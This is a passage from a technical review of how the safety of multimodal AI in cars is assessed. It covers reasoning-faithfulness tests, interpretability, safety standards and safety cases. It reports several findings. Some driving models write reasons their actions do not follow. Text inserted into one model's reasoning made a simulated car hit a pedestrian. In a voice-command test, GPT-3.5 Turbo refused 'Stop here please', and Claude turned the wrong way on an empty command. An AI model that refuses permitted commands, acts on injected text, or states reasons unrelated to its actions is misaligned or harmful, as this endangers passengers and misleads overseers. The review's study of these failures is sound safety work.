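*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach with eight open VLMs and about 5,300 pairs of pictures that differ by one object. For each pair, it measures how far removing the object shifts the probabilities of the possible answers:

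$$\text{shift}=\frac12\sum_k|p_k-p'_k|$$

The faithfulness score is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the object. A simpler score counts a failure only when the top answer changes and the explanation leaves out the object. This score is nearly useless because if removing objects changes the answer in 5% of cases, a model that never mentions them still scores 95%.

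The models sometimes left out an object whose removal changed the probabilities a lot, and mentioned others that made little difference. Explanations written after the answer matched the measured effects better than reasoning written before it. An explanation written afterwards can't have caused the answer, so the test measures whether the text identifies influential evidence, not whether the model used the text to reach its answer.

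Other work finds similar gaps. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) gives examples of models answering correctly after misdescribing the image, and one of a model answering wrongly after describing it accurately. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered the visual and textual steps in models that mix both in their reasoning, and found the visual part unfaithful. They blame training that rewards a model for including visual steps, whether or not those steps are correct. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) asks people and VLMs to state a decision rule before applying it, and concludes that VLMs, unlike people, don't keep to their rules.

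Tests that edit the reasoning can also mislead, because a model may change its answer simply because it follows any inserted text, even if it would not normally rely on its own reasoning. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) argues that this effect dominates in medical VLMs and that earlier tests didn't control for it.

### Whether a driving model's reasons cause its path

Some driving VLAs write a reason, such as "stop to yield to the pedestrian", before they produce a path, but the path may not depend on that reason. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the component that generates the path in Nvidia's Alpamayo attends to the camera images, the car's recent motion and the prompt as well as the written reasoning.

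In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 50,000 driving samples and removed one kind of information at a time. The scores below are for planning three seconds ahead in simulation, and higher is better.

| Version | Score |
|---|---:|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.38 |
| Same, with a contradictory decision put into the reasoning | 92.17 |
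| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no camera images | 92.54 |
| With reasoning and images, no speed, past motion or route | 79.19 |

Neither the reasoning nor the cameras made a measurable difference. A test that a model can pass without images mostly rewards continuing the current motion, so it can't show whether reasoning would help when a child runs into the road. An experiment by Song and colleagues is more convincing. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded past motion, for example from left to right. In every output they inspected, the model still wrote correct reasoning for the original direction but planned a path in the opposite one.

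Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four finished models and measured how far the planned path moved on average. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives these distances in metres and shows how often the unedited path ended on the side, left or right, stated in the reasoning.

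| Model and test set | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Path matches stated side |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 2.37 | 187 of 202 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

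For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. AutoVLA's path still matched the side named in its text about nine times in ten, perhaps because the model also receives a driving instruction that could determine both the text and the path.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to a rewritten decision, which had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues treat this effect as weak, but blanking every camera is an extreme comparison. The rewritten decision moved the end of the path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could put a car in the wrong lane. The low agreement between Alpamayo's path and the side stated in its reasoning may also be partly an artefact of the measurement. The reasoning often describes small moves within a lane, such as "nudge right", and on a road that bends left, a path that included such a move would still end on the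 left.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, reached similar conclusions about ORION and Alpamayo in the driving simulator CARLA. ORION's stated intentions to speed up or slow down matched its actions in 74–100% of cases, depending on the situation. But when the researchers inserted text into ORION's reasoning, the planned path changed regardless of what the text meant. Reasoning that had previously made ORION brake shortened the planned distance by 0.44 metres on average, the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85.

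The meaning of inserted reasoning text affected how Alpamayo-1.5 drove. On an empty road, inserting reasoning about a car ahead left the vehicle 20.1 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues also placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped without the inserted text. When a stopped car blocked the lane, the same text had no effect. Alpamayo learned from real footage, so it may have interpreted the simulated images less well and relied more on text than it would on a real road.

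In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found that replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning didn't change its planned path, but they tested this on only one scene. The larger experiments, which suggest that its reasoning has some influence, are better evidence. Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models which visible objects affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to error in the planned path ($r=-0.1$), but with only 13 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so a moderate relation is possible.

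These experiments show why agreement between a model's words and actions isn't enough to establish how it decided. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) prove that if a model computes its actions through its stated reasoning, the two must agree, but a model whose reasoning and actions agree may compute its actions another way. They also distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance whether or not it describes the real process. Faithful reasoning can be dangerous because a false sentence in it can cause a crash, as happened in the simulated pedestrian trials.

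### Looking at internal features

A more direct approach examines the vectors inside the network. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those vectors, such as whether a pedestrian is present. The separate predictors of robot failure described earlier are probes. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the relevant part of the vector and check whether the car's path changes.

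Sparse autoencoders look for features without a list of concepts to start from. They approximate an internal vector $h$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a feature, and most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero for any one input. Researchers then name each feature by inspecting the inputs that activate it. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies the method to image encoders and, in exploratory experiments, to the VLM LLaVA 1.5. It reports that the features are valid and interpretable.

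A safety argument also needs the features to be reproducible. Suppose an engineer finds a "pedestrian" feature, but a second autoencoder trained on the same model from a different random seed doesn't have it. The feature may then reflect the autoencoder more than the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear when the autoencoder was retrained. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns.

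Groups of the unstable features covered the same small region of the vector space each time, so the features weren't pure noise. Two autoencoders can divide one region into different features, just as two people can describe the same flat map with different pairs of axes. An engineer who wants to monitor such a region should therefore track the whole group rather than a single feature. These results may not hold for a particular VLM or VLA, so its developer would need to repeat the retraining test on that model.

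### What an end-to-end driver leaves to inspect

In a conventional driving system, a detector passes a list of objects to a planner. After a car hits a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian is on that list. If the pedestrian is missing, the detector failed. If the pedestrian is listed in the right place, the fault is probably in a later stage. The engineer can also add a missing pedestrian by hand and run the planner again, which is an exact causal test. Mondal and Jagtap complain that DriveTransformer, as a single network, removes this checkpoint.

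Their description is too strong. *DriveTransformer* (Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with separate queries for road users, map elements and the planned route. The network predicts boxes around road users, but the planner doesn't take the finished list of boxes as input. Instead, the planning queries exchange information with the other queries at every layer and also draw directly on the sensor features. A correct box around a pedestrian therefore doesn't prove that the planner took the pedestrian into account, and editing the list wouldn't change the route. As evidence of how the model decided, the boxes are much like Alpamayo's written reasons, although they are easier to check against the camera picture.

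An explicit list has a cost too, since it can leave out the uncertain detections that a planner needs.

### Whether anyone needs an explanation

Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* that explaining an opaque model afterwards is the wrong goal. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her strongest evidence comes from tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records, from which a few short rules can predict reoffending about as well as a proprietary system.

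This is harder to apply to pixels and lidar points, which mean little individually. Rudin points to image models that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but these perform narrow classification tasks. Mondal and Jagtap describe IA-ViT, an image Transformer with a built-in interpreter that highlights the patches behind each prediction. On deletion and insertion tests, it beats explanation methods applied after training. But its interpreter learns to imitate the part of the model that makes the prediction, so Rudin's objection still applies.

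Alex John London (2019) takes the opposite position in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has often adopted treatments that had convincing explanations but turned out to be useless or harmful. He concludes that careful evidence of accuracy in a defined use matters more than an explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add a more practical objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map over part of a lung shows that the area influenced the model's output, but not whether the model responded to pneumonia or to an irrelevant detail there. They recommend thorough validation over explanations of individual decisions, but still see a use for explanations in checking models for faults.

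Later replies disagree. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argued that regulators should concentrate on safety and effectiveness in clinical trials, because explanations generated after a decision may not give the real reasons for it. Foutter and colleagues defend faithful reasoning because a driving model that acts on its stated reasons should cope better with rare situations. They trained a model with rewards for consistent reasoning, and it responded to unusual changes in synthetic scenes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman et al., 2026) makes a similar claim for vision-language models. The last two papers measure faithfulness through observable behaviour, so better performance in their tests doesn't prove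 that the written reasons cause the decisions.

London's argument is strongest where validation is feasible. A hospital can test a scan reader on thousands of patients and compare the outcomes, so a faithful explanation might add little. Fatal driving errors are too rare for testing before release to rule them out, so developers need other evidence, which could include knowing why a model brakes. The aspirin comparison is also weaker for models that developers update, because retraining may change how a model reaches the same accuracy, while the chemical in a tablet stays the same.

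## How safety standards turn hazards into requirements

Safety engineers start with an injury, work back to the hazards that could cause it, and only then decide what each component has to do, whereas tests of a model's accuracy, robustness or explanations start with the model. A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to harm. A car that keeps moving towards a person without braking is therefore a hazard, but a camera network's failure to detect a pedestrian is not.

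### From a missed pedestrian to an integrity level

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) analyses SMIRK, a demonstration system for automatic emergency braking in a simulated car. SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead and estimates the time to collision. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one and further checks confirm the detection, the car brakes at full power. The network is an ordinary object detector, but engineers could analyse a multimodal Transformer in that role the same way.

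SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. The system may miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it may brake hard when nobody is there, which they call ghost braking.

Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by four Qualcomm engineers (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), describes the scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, with survival uncertain). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is the probability of being in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where they can hardly avoid it.

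The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. If no rating is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers: a sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. Lower sums give "QM", for quality management, which means ordinary quality procedures are enough.

SMIRK's developers described severity and controllability in words. The numbers below are one interpretation of those descriptions, with assumed exposure ratings.

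| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Missed pedestrian, driver at the wheel | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Missed pedestrian, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Ghost braking in traffic | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Missed pedestrian, driver at the wheel, few people on foot | 3 | 2 | 1 | QM |

Removing the driver raises the level for missing a pedestrian from B to D, although the network and its accuracy stay the same. With a driver, ghost braking gets a higher level than missing a pedestrian, because the driver can still brake for a person the system missed but can't counteract sudden full braking. Ghost braking also occurs on real roads. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in the American trucking press, mentions 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle ahead, in some cases stopping completely in a traffic lane.

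None of the three ratings measures how often the component fails. Exposure describes the traffic, and the integrity level determines how strictly engineers must develop and check the component. For level D, ISO 26262 also sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. It sets no such target for software errors, so no accuracy score corresponds to level D.

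### What the network must see, and by when

The next step is to calculate how far away the network must recognise the pedestrian. If $v$ is the car's speed, $t$ the time from taking the image to full braking, and $a$ the rate at which the car then slows, the stopping distance is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 70 km/h, SMIRK's maximum speed, a car travels 9.7 metres during a half-second delay. It then needs another 24 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², as it might on a dry road, or 47 metres at half that rate, as it might on a slippery one. The network must therefore recognise the pedestrian in an image taken from about 33 metres away on the dry road and 57 metres away on the slippery one.

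A real car travelling at up to 70 km/h on a wet, unlit road might therefore be required to recognise, from at least 57 metres away, any pedestrian in or entering its path. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a similar requirement for pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. It adds that engineers can set less demanding requirements for the network if a conventional component provides a backup.

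SMIRK's requirements include the following:

- The network misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.
- It averages at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The second requirement limits runs of misses, which an average can't do, and it is stricter than it looks. If a detector missed pedestrians in 7% of images, and each miss were independent of the others, 4.2% of sequences would contain two or more misses, over four times the permitted share. To pass, the detector would need a miss rate of about 3.3%. The limit on false detections would allow 36 an hour if the network ran continuously at ten images a second. That limit is acceptable only because SMIRK does not use the network until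 the radar detects something on a collision course.

A benchmark average can't show whether a model meets these requirements. The nuScenes score combines many kinds of objects at many distances, so a model could improve its score by locating parked cars more accurately while missing pedestrians on dark, wet roads. To check these requirements, engineers need separate results for the relevant conditions, from enough independent encounters to support the claimed rate.

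SMIRK also shows how a safety requirement can lose its connection to the hazard. Its developers took their 93% accuracy threshold from an example in AMLAS and checked it in simulation, rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of deaths. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Limiting where the system works

Engineers can make a requirement easier to meet by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). SMIRK's ODD covers rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Excluding other traffic removes the most obvious danger of ghost braking, which is a collision with the car behind.

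Manufacturers can't always choose such easy conditions. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes a US rule, adopted in 2024, that requires new cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). On 24 November 2026, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency cited tests in which systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

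Carmakers want changes to the requirements as well as more time. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* quotes their trade association's argument that the current rule would make cars behave erratically. SMIRK's two hazards involve the same trade-off, since a system that brakes on weaker evidence will overlook fewer people but will more often brake unnecessarily.

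### Harm when nothing is broken

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a crashed processor or a broken camera cable. But a network that misses a pedestrian in low sun may be running exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers this kind of harm, along with foreseeable misuse.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) describe the procedure in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour, such as low sun behind a person in dark clothes. They classify scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Verification tests the known unsafe scenarios, while validation searches for unknown ones. Engineers must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, for example because it is no greater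 than the risk posed by a competent human driver.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how engineers can miss a hazard if they use only ISO 26262. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If the perception software mistakes a similar nearby road for the motorway, it may offer the feature where the car can't steer safely. They rated this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which adds up to 6 and gives only QM (quality management). ISO 21448 still requires engineers to assess the remaining risk, because both severity and controllability are above zero.

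From this hazard they derived requirements for the software that checks whether the car is inside its ODD. It must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate a confidence score at least five times a second, and the car must alert the driver and slow down if the score falls below 0.80.

These numbers are a proof of concept, and they are not very consistent with each other. Five classifications a second make 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit allows one. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an acceptable risk for the whole car. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours means 1,000 per million kilometres, so a safety argument needs evidence that the driver and other safeguards would stop 999 of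 them from causing such an event.

### Requirements for data and trained models

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds rules for AI in road vehicles. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the specification's AI safety lifecycle as an extension of the V-model in ISO 26262. On the left side of the V, engineers divide requirements for the car into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. On the right side, they test each part and then the assembled system against the matching requirements. Machine learning fits this process poorly because nobody writes requirements for individual weights, and training data take the place of part of the design.

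ISO/PAS 8800 therefore requires engineers to link each safety requirement for the AI to requirements for the dataset. If the network must recognise pedestrians at 57 metres in the dark, the data must include enough examples of this. Before the document existed, SMIRK's developers set similar requirements for distance, walking speed, viewing angle and partly hidden people. They also required fair representation by age and gender, but in their simulator's catalogue all the children were boys and all the road workers were men. An accuracy score on images from the same simulator wouldn't reveal this gap.

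The lifecycle continues after training, when engineers test the model alone and in the car, monitor it in use, and approve each modified version before release. If the model can't meet a requirement, engineers can change the system around it by restricting its operating conditions or adding different sensors (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025).

Hodge and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 sets out what developers must achieve but not how to verify or quantify it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), written partly by engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon, similarly argues that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from the car's safety requirements to the AI's but gives no specific method, and assumes that someone has already analysed the whole car. Engineers still need a way to connect measures such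 as a detector's miss rate with the risk of a collision, which is the problem in the motorway example.

The criticism is fair, although a fixed test method could soon be out of date in such a fast-changing field. Hodge and colleagues also offer their own method, which uses language models to generate rare test scenarios. Nolte and colleagues add that a hand-written driving program would also meet situations its developers hadn't foreseen, so AI isn't the main source of the difficulty. AI does add dependence on datasets, opaque decisions and large changes in output after small changes in input.

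Two further documents cover the whole automated vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating vehicles that drive themselves at least part of the time. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many topics the case must address, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance. A developer therefore can't comply with UL 4600 by reporting a benchmark score, and an assessor has to judge whether the argument in the safety case is sound.

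### When another company trained the model

These lifecycles work best when one company controls the model from data collection to release, but many multimodal models start from a component that another company trained on web data. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, divide assurance into upstream work on the general-purpose model and its training, and downstream work on the model's behaviour in a particular vehicle. The carmaker is responsible for the vehicle but usually can't inspect or change what happened upstream.

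A carmaker that uses OpenAI's CLIP as a vision encoder, for example, can't trace a requirement about pedestrians at night to the training images, because OpenAI never released them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that ISO 26262 allows "proven-in-use" arguments for existing software. But a good service record may not make up for the missing images, since a record of answering questions online is poor evidence of how a model will perform in traffic.

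Feakins and colleagues tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken commands into vehicle actions. They spoke the same 30 commands to each. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, with an average total delay of 1.8 seconds. A car at 70 km/h travels about 36 metres in that time. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.1 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 105 seconds.

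Two of the other failures show why the division matters. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. Feakins and colleagues trace this to upstream training that makes models refuse too readily. In the other, the speech recogniser returned no text for a command to slow down and move right, and Claude chose to change lanes to the left. A simple downstream check for an empty command would have prevented this.

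The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. Each command was spoken live, so the models received different transcriptions and the results don't allow a fair ranking. Feakins and colleagues also conclude that models that reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. They tested one preview model and abandoned their test of a second because it was too slow, which is too little evidence for that conclusion. A smaller model built to run on the car's own computer might respond faster.

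They also find that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short passages on value alignment, which it defines partly as behaviour that matches what people intend. One suggested measure is to specify values for the model. With a closed model, this mostly means writing instructions in the prompt, and nobody has shown that prompting is reliable enough for safety-critical use. The carmaker can still keep the model at one version, test it throughout the ODD, and limit which actions it can trigger. If a supplier changes a cloud model without notice, it would be hard to meet the duty to approve each modified version.

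### Aviation

The rules for conventional airborne software fit neural networks badly. Engineers must trace code to requirements, and for the most critical functions their tests must exercise every decision in the code. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, so a single image may exercise nearly all of it without showing that the weights are right.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, developed learning assurance to fill this gap. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks for evidence that the data cover the ODD, that the training process was sound, and that the trained model performs as required. Engineers verify the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its behaviour. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed regulatory text on trustworthy AI.

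A joint European and American industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, sets out a development process for the same purpose. Its drafts focus on models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. This approach suits the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, but it suits a VLM pretrained on billions of web images much less, because the developer can't show what the data cover, even if the model's weights never change after installation.

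### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of a harm. Engineers often divide the likelihood into the chance that a dangerous situation occurs and the chance that it leads to harm.

Suppose one scan in 500 shows a collapsed lung and a model misses 5% of these cases, which is one missed case per 10,000 scans. If the model only decides which scans a radiologist reads first, the delay might harm one in 100 of the patients it misses, or one patient per million scans. If the model clears scans without a radiologist, it might harm one in five of them, or one patient per 50,000 scans. The risk is 20 times as high, although the model and its accuracy are the same. ISO 14971 ranks safer design above warnings, so a note in the manual that the model may miss collapsed lungs would be the weakest protection.

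The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers a product's whole life, including its training data, results for patient subgroups and monitoring after sale. Separate guidance from December 2024 lets manufacturers get specified future updates authorised in advance if they describe how they will test each one. This suits planned retraining on new scans better than cases where an upstream supplier unexpectedly replaces a model.

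### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but doing so doesn't satisfy the robustness or cybersecurity requirements. The robustness rules cover errors and faults, with backup plans as one possible measure. The cybersecurity rules explicitly cover adversarial examples and manipulated training data.

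These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain systems for recruitment or critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028.

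In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 binds car and aircraft manufacturers only indirectly. The European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws.

Feakins and colleagues ask whether companies that build on someone else's model will have duties under the Act that they can't fulfil without access to the model's internals. The Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build on them, and it requires a supplier to a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will give. These provisions could help a hospital software company negotiate with its supplier, but they don't guarantee that the company will see the training data.

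## Building a safety case for a multimodal model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a multimodal model, the difficult part is arguing from a test result to a claim about injuries, so engineers write down every step of that argument for reviewers to challenge.

### Claims, strategies, context and evidence

Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a few standard kinds of element:

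- A goal is a claim that can be true or false, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its path".
- A strategy explains how smaller goals support a larger one, for example by dealing with each hazard in turn.
- Context states the conditions under which a claim applies, such as the ODD or the version of the model.
- A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- Assumptions and justifications record what the engineers took for granted and why they chose a strategy.

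For an emergency braking system, the top goal might be that the system is acceptably safe on rural roads in daylight. A strategy splits this goal into two, one for missed pedestrians and one for braking when nobody is there. Under the goal for missed pedestrians, the engineers might claim that the detector misses at most 7% of people within 50 metres, and cite a test report. A reviewer can then accept the report but dispute that 7% is low enough.

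A tidy GSN diagram can still contain a bad argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* points out that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

### AMLAS and SACE

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York, sets out what evidence engineers should produce for a machine-learning component. It has six stages, and engineers finish each one by filling in a GSN template.

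| Stage | Work | Main outputs besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which system safety requirements the component must meet | Requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable performance and robustness | Machine-learning safety requirements and a check that they are valid |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements with a justification, three datasets, a collection log and validation results |
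| 4. Learning | Train and compare candidate models | The chosen model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data its developers never saw, or prove properties of it | Verification results and a log |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system and test both together | Integration results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

In the data stage, engineers must show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Showing completeness quickly becomes demanding because the number of combinations multiplies with each condition. A road-sign recognition system with 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of obstruction has 16,856 combinations. Engineers must find the combinations with no images and explain why each gap is acceptable.

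The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they keep the data from the developers. A developer who saw an image the model got wrong could train the model to get that image right without fixing the general weakness that caused the error.

AMLAS covers only the component, and its argument depends on engineers having given the component the right safety requirements. A companion method from York, published in 2022 as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, covers the system around it. Under SACE, engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, decide how the system should operate safely, and derive requirements for each level of the design. They also analyse failures and plan for what happens when the system leaves its operating context. In a car, SACE would cover what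 the vehicle does when it can't detect pedestrians reliably, and AMLAS would cover whether the detector meets its permitted miss rate.

### SMIRK as a precedent

The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, is a rare complete example that anyone can inspect. SMIRK's detector is a convolutional network with about 7.5 million parameters. The team trained it from scratch on simulated images they had generated themselves, so they could trace all of its training data. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network then tested it on 208,884 other images.

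SMIRK also has an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects objects unlike those in the training data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives the results with and without the detector.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | At most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
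| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone made too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem, but it also rejected real pedestrians. The combined system's rate of repeated misses was 2.3%, above the 1% allowed by the written requirement. The testers still concluded that SMIRK met every requirement because they compared that rate with a limit of 3%.

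Most of the additional misses involved a simulated male construction worker. The test images also showed a woman in business clothes and a boy. Switching on the anomaly detector raised the number of images in which the system missed the construction worker from 54 to 2,600. For the woman, the number rose from 74 to 87. Nobody in the training images was a construction worker, so the anomaly detector probably treated him as an unfamiliar object. The SMIRK team describe children as the most troublesome group, which is true over all distances. But within 80 metres, the range that the requirements cover, the system missed the boy in only 294 images.

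The large number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. About 203,000 of them show a pedestrian, but they come from 1,848 simulated scenes with the same three people, so the sample size for judging how SMIRK handles people it hasn't seen before is three.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in every scenario, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and hit them at almost full speed. The test counted as a pass because SMIRK only had to start braking. No detector could have prevented that collision, so it can only be addressed in the safety case for the whole car, for example by requiring a lower speed where people may be close to the road.

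SMIRK never braked for the geometric shapes that stood in for other objects, in 13 scenarios and 13 slightly varied repeats. Even if these 26 tests had been random samples of real traffic, the upper bound on the rate of false braking would be about 11%. The simulator also contained no animals, signs or litter unless the team added them, so the tests provide little evidence about how SMIRK would respond to the objects on a real road.

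The partner companies were reluctant to be named in any way that might suggest liability, and the team removed most records of who had contributed what. That may be acceptable for a simulator, but a safety case for a real car needs someone who is accountable for it. The team published the requirements, the argument and the results for each group. Without these, nobody outside the project could have found the problems with the 3% limit and the construction worker.

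### RAISE and a car that takes instructions

A passenger might tell a car that follows spoken or written instructions to reverse towards someone, a hazard that SMIRK doesn't have. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) developed a method called RAISE for such vehicles in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, and used it to write a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA that drives using a camera.

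The safety case started with a hazard analysis of five functions, including processing camera images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. The analysis combined these with nine situations, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each combination, engineers work out what would happen if the function failed and rate the severity, exposure and controllability.

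RAISE adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. This is useful because a car that refused every instruction would never follow a dangerous one, but would also ignore a passenger telling it to stop for a child.

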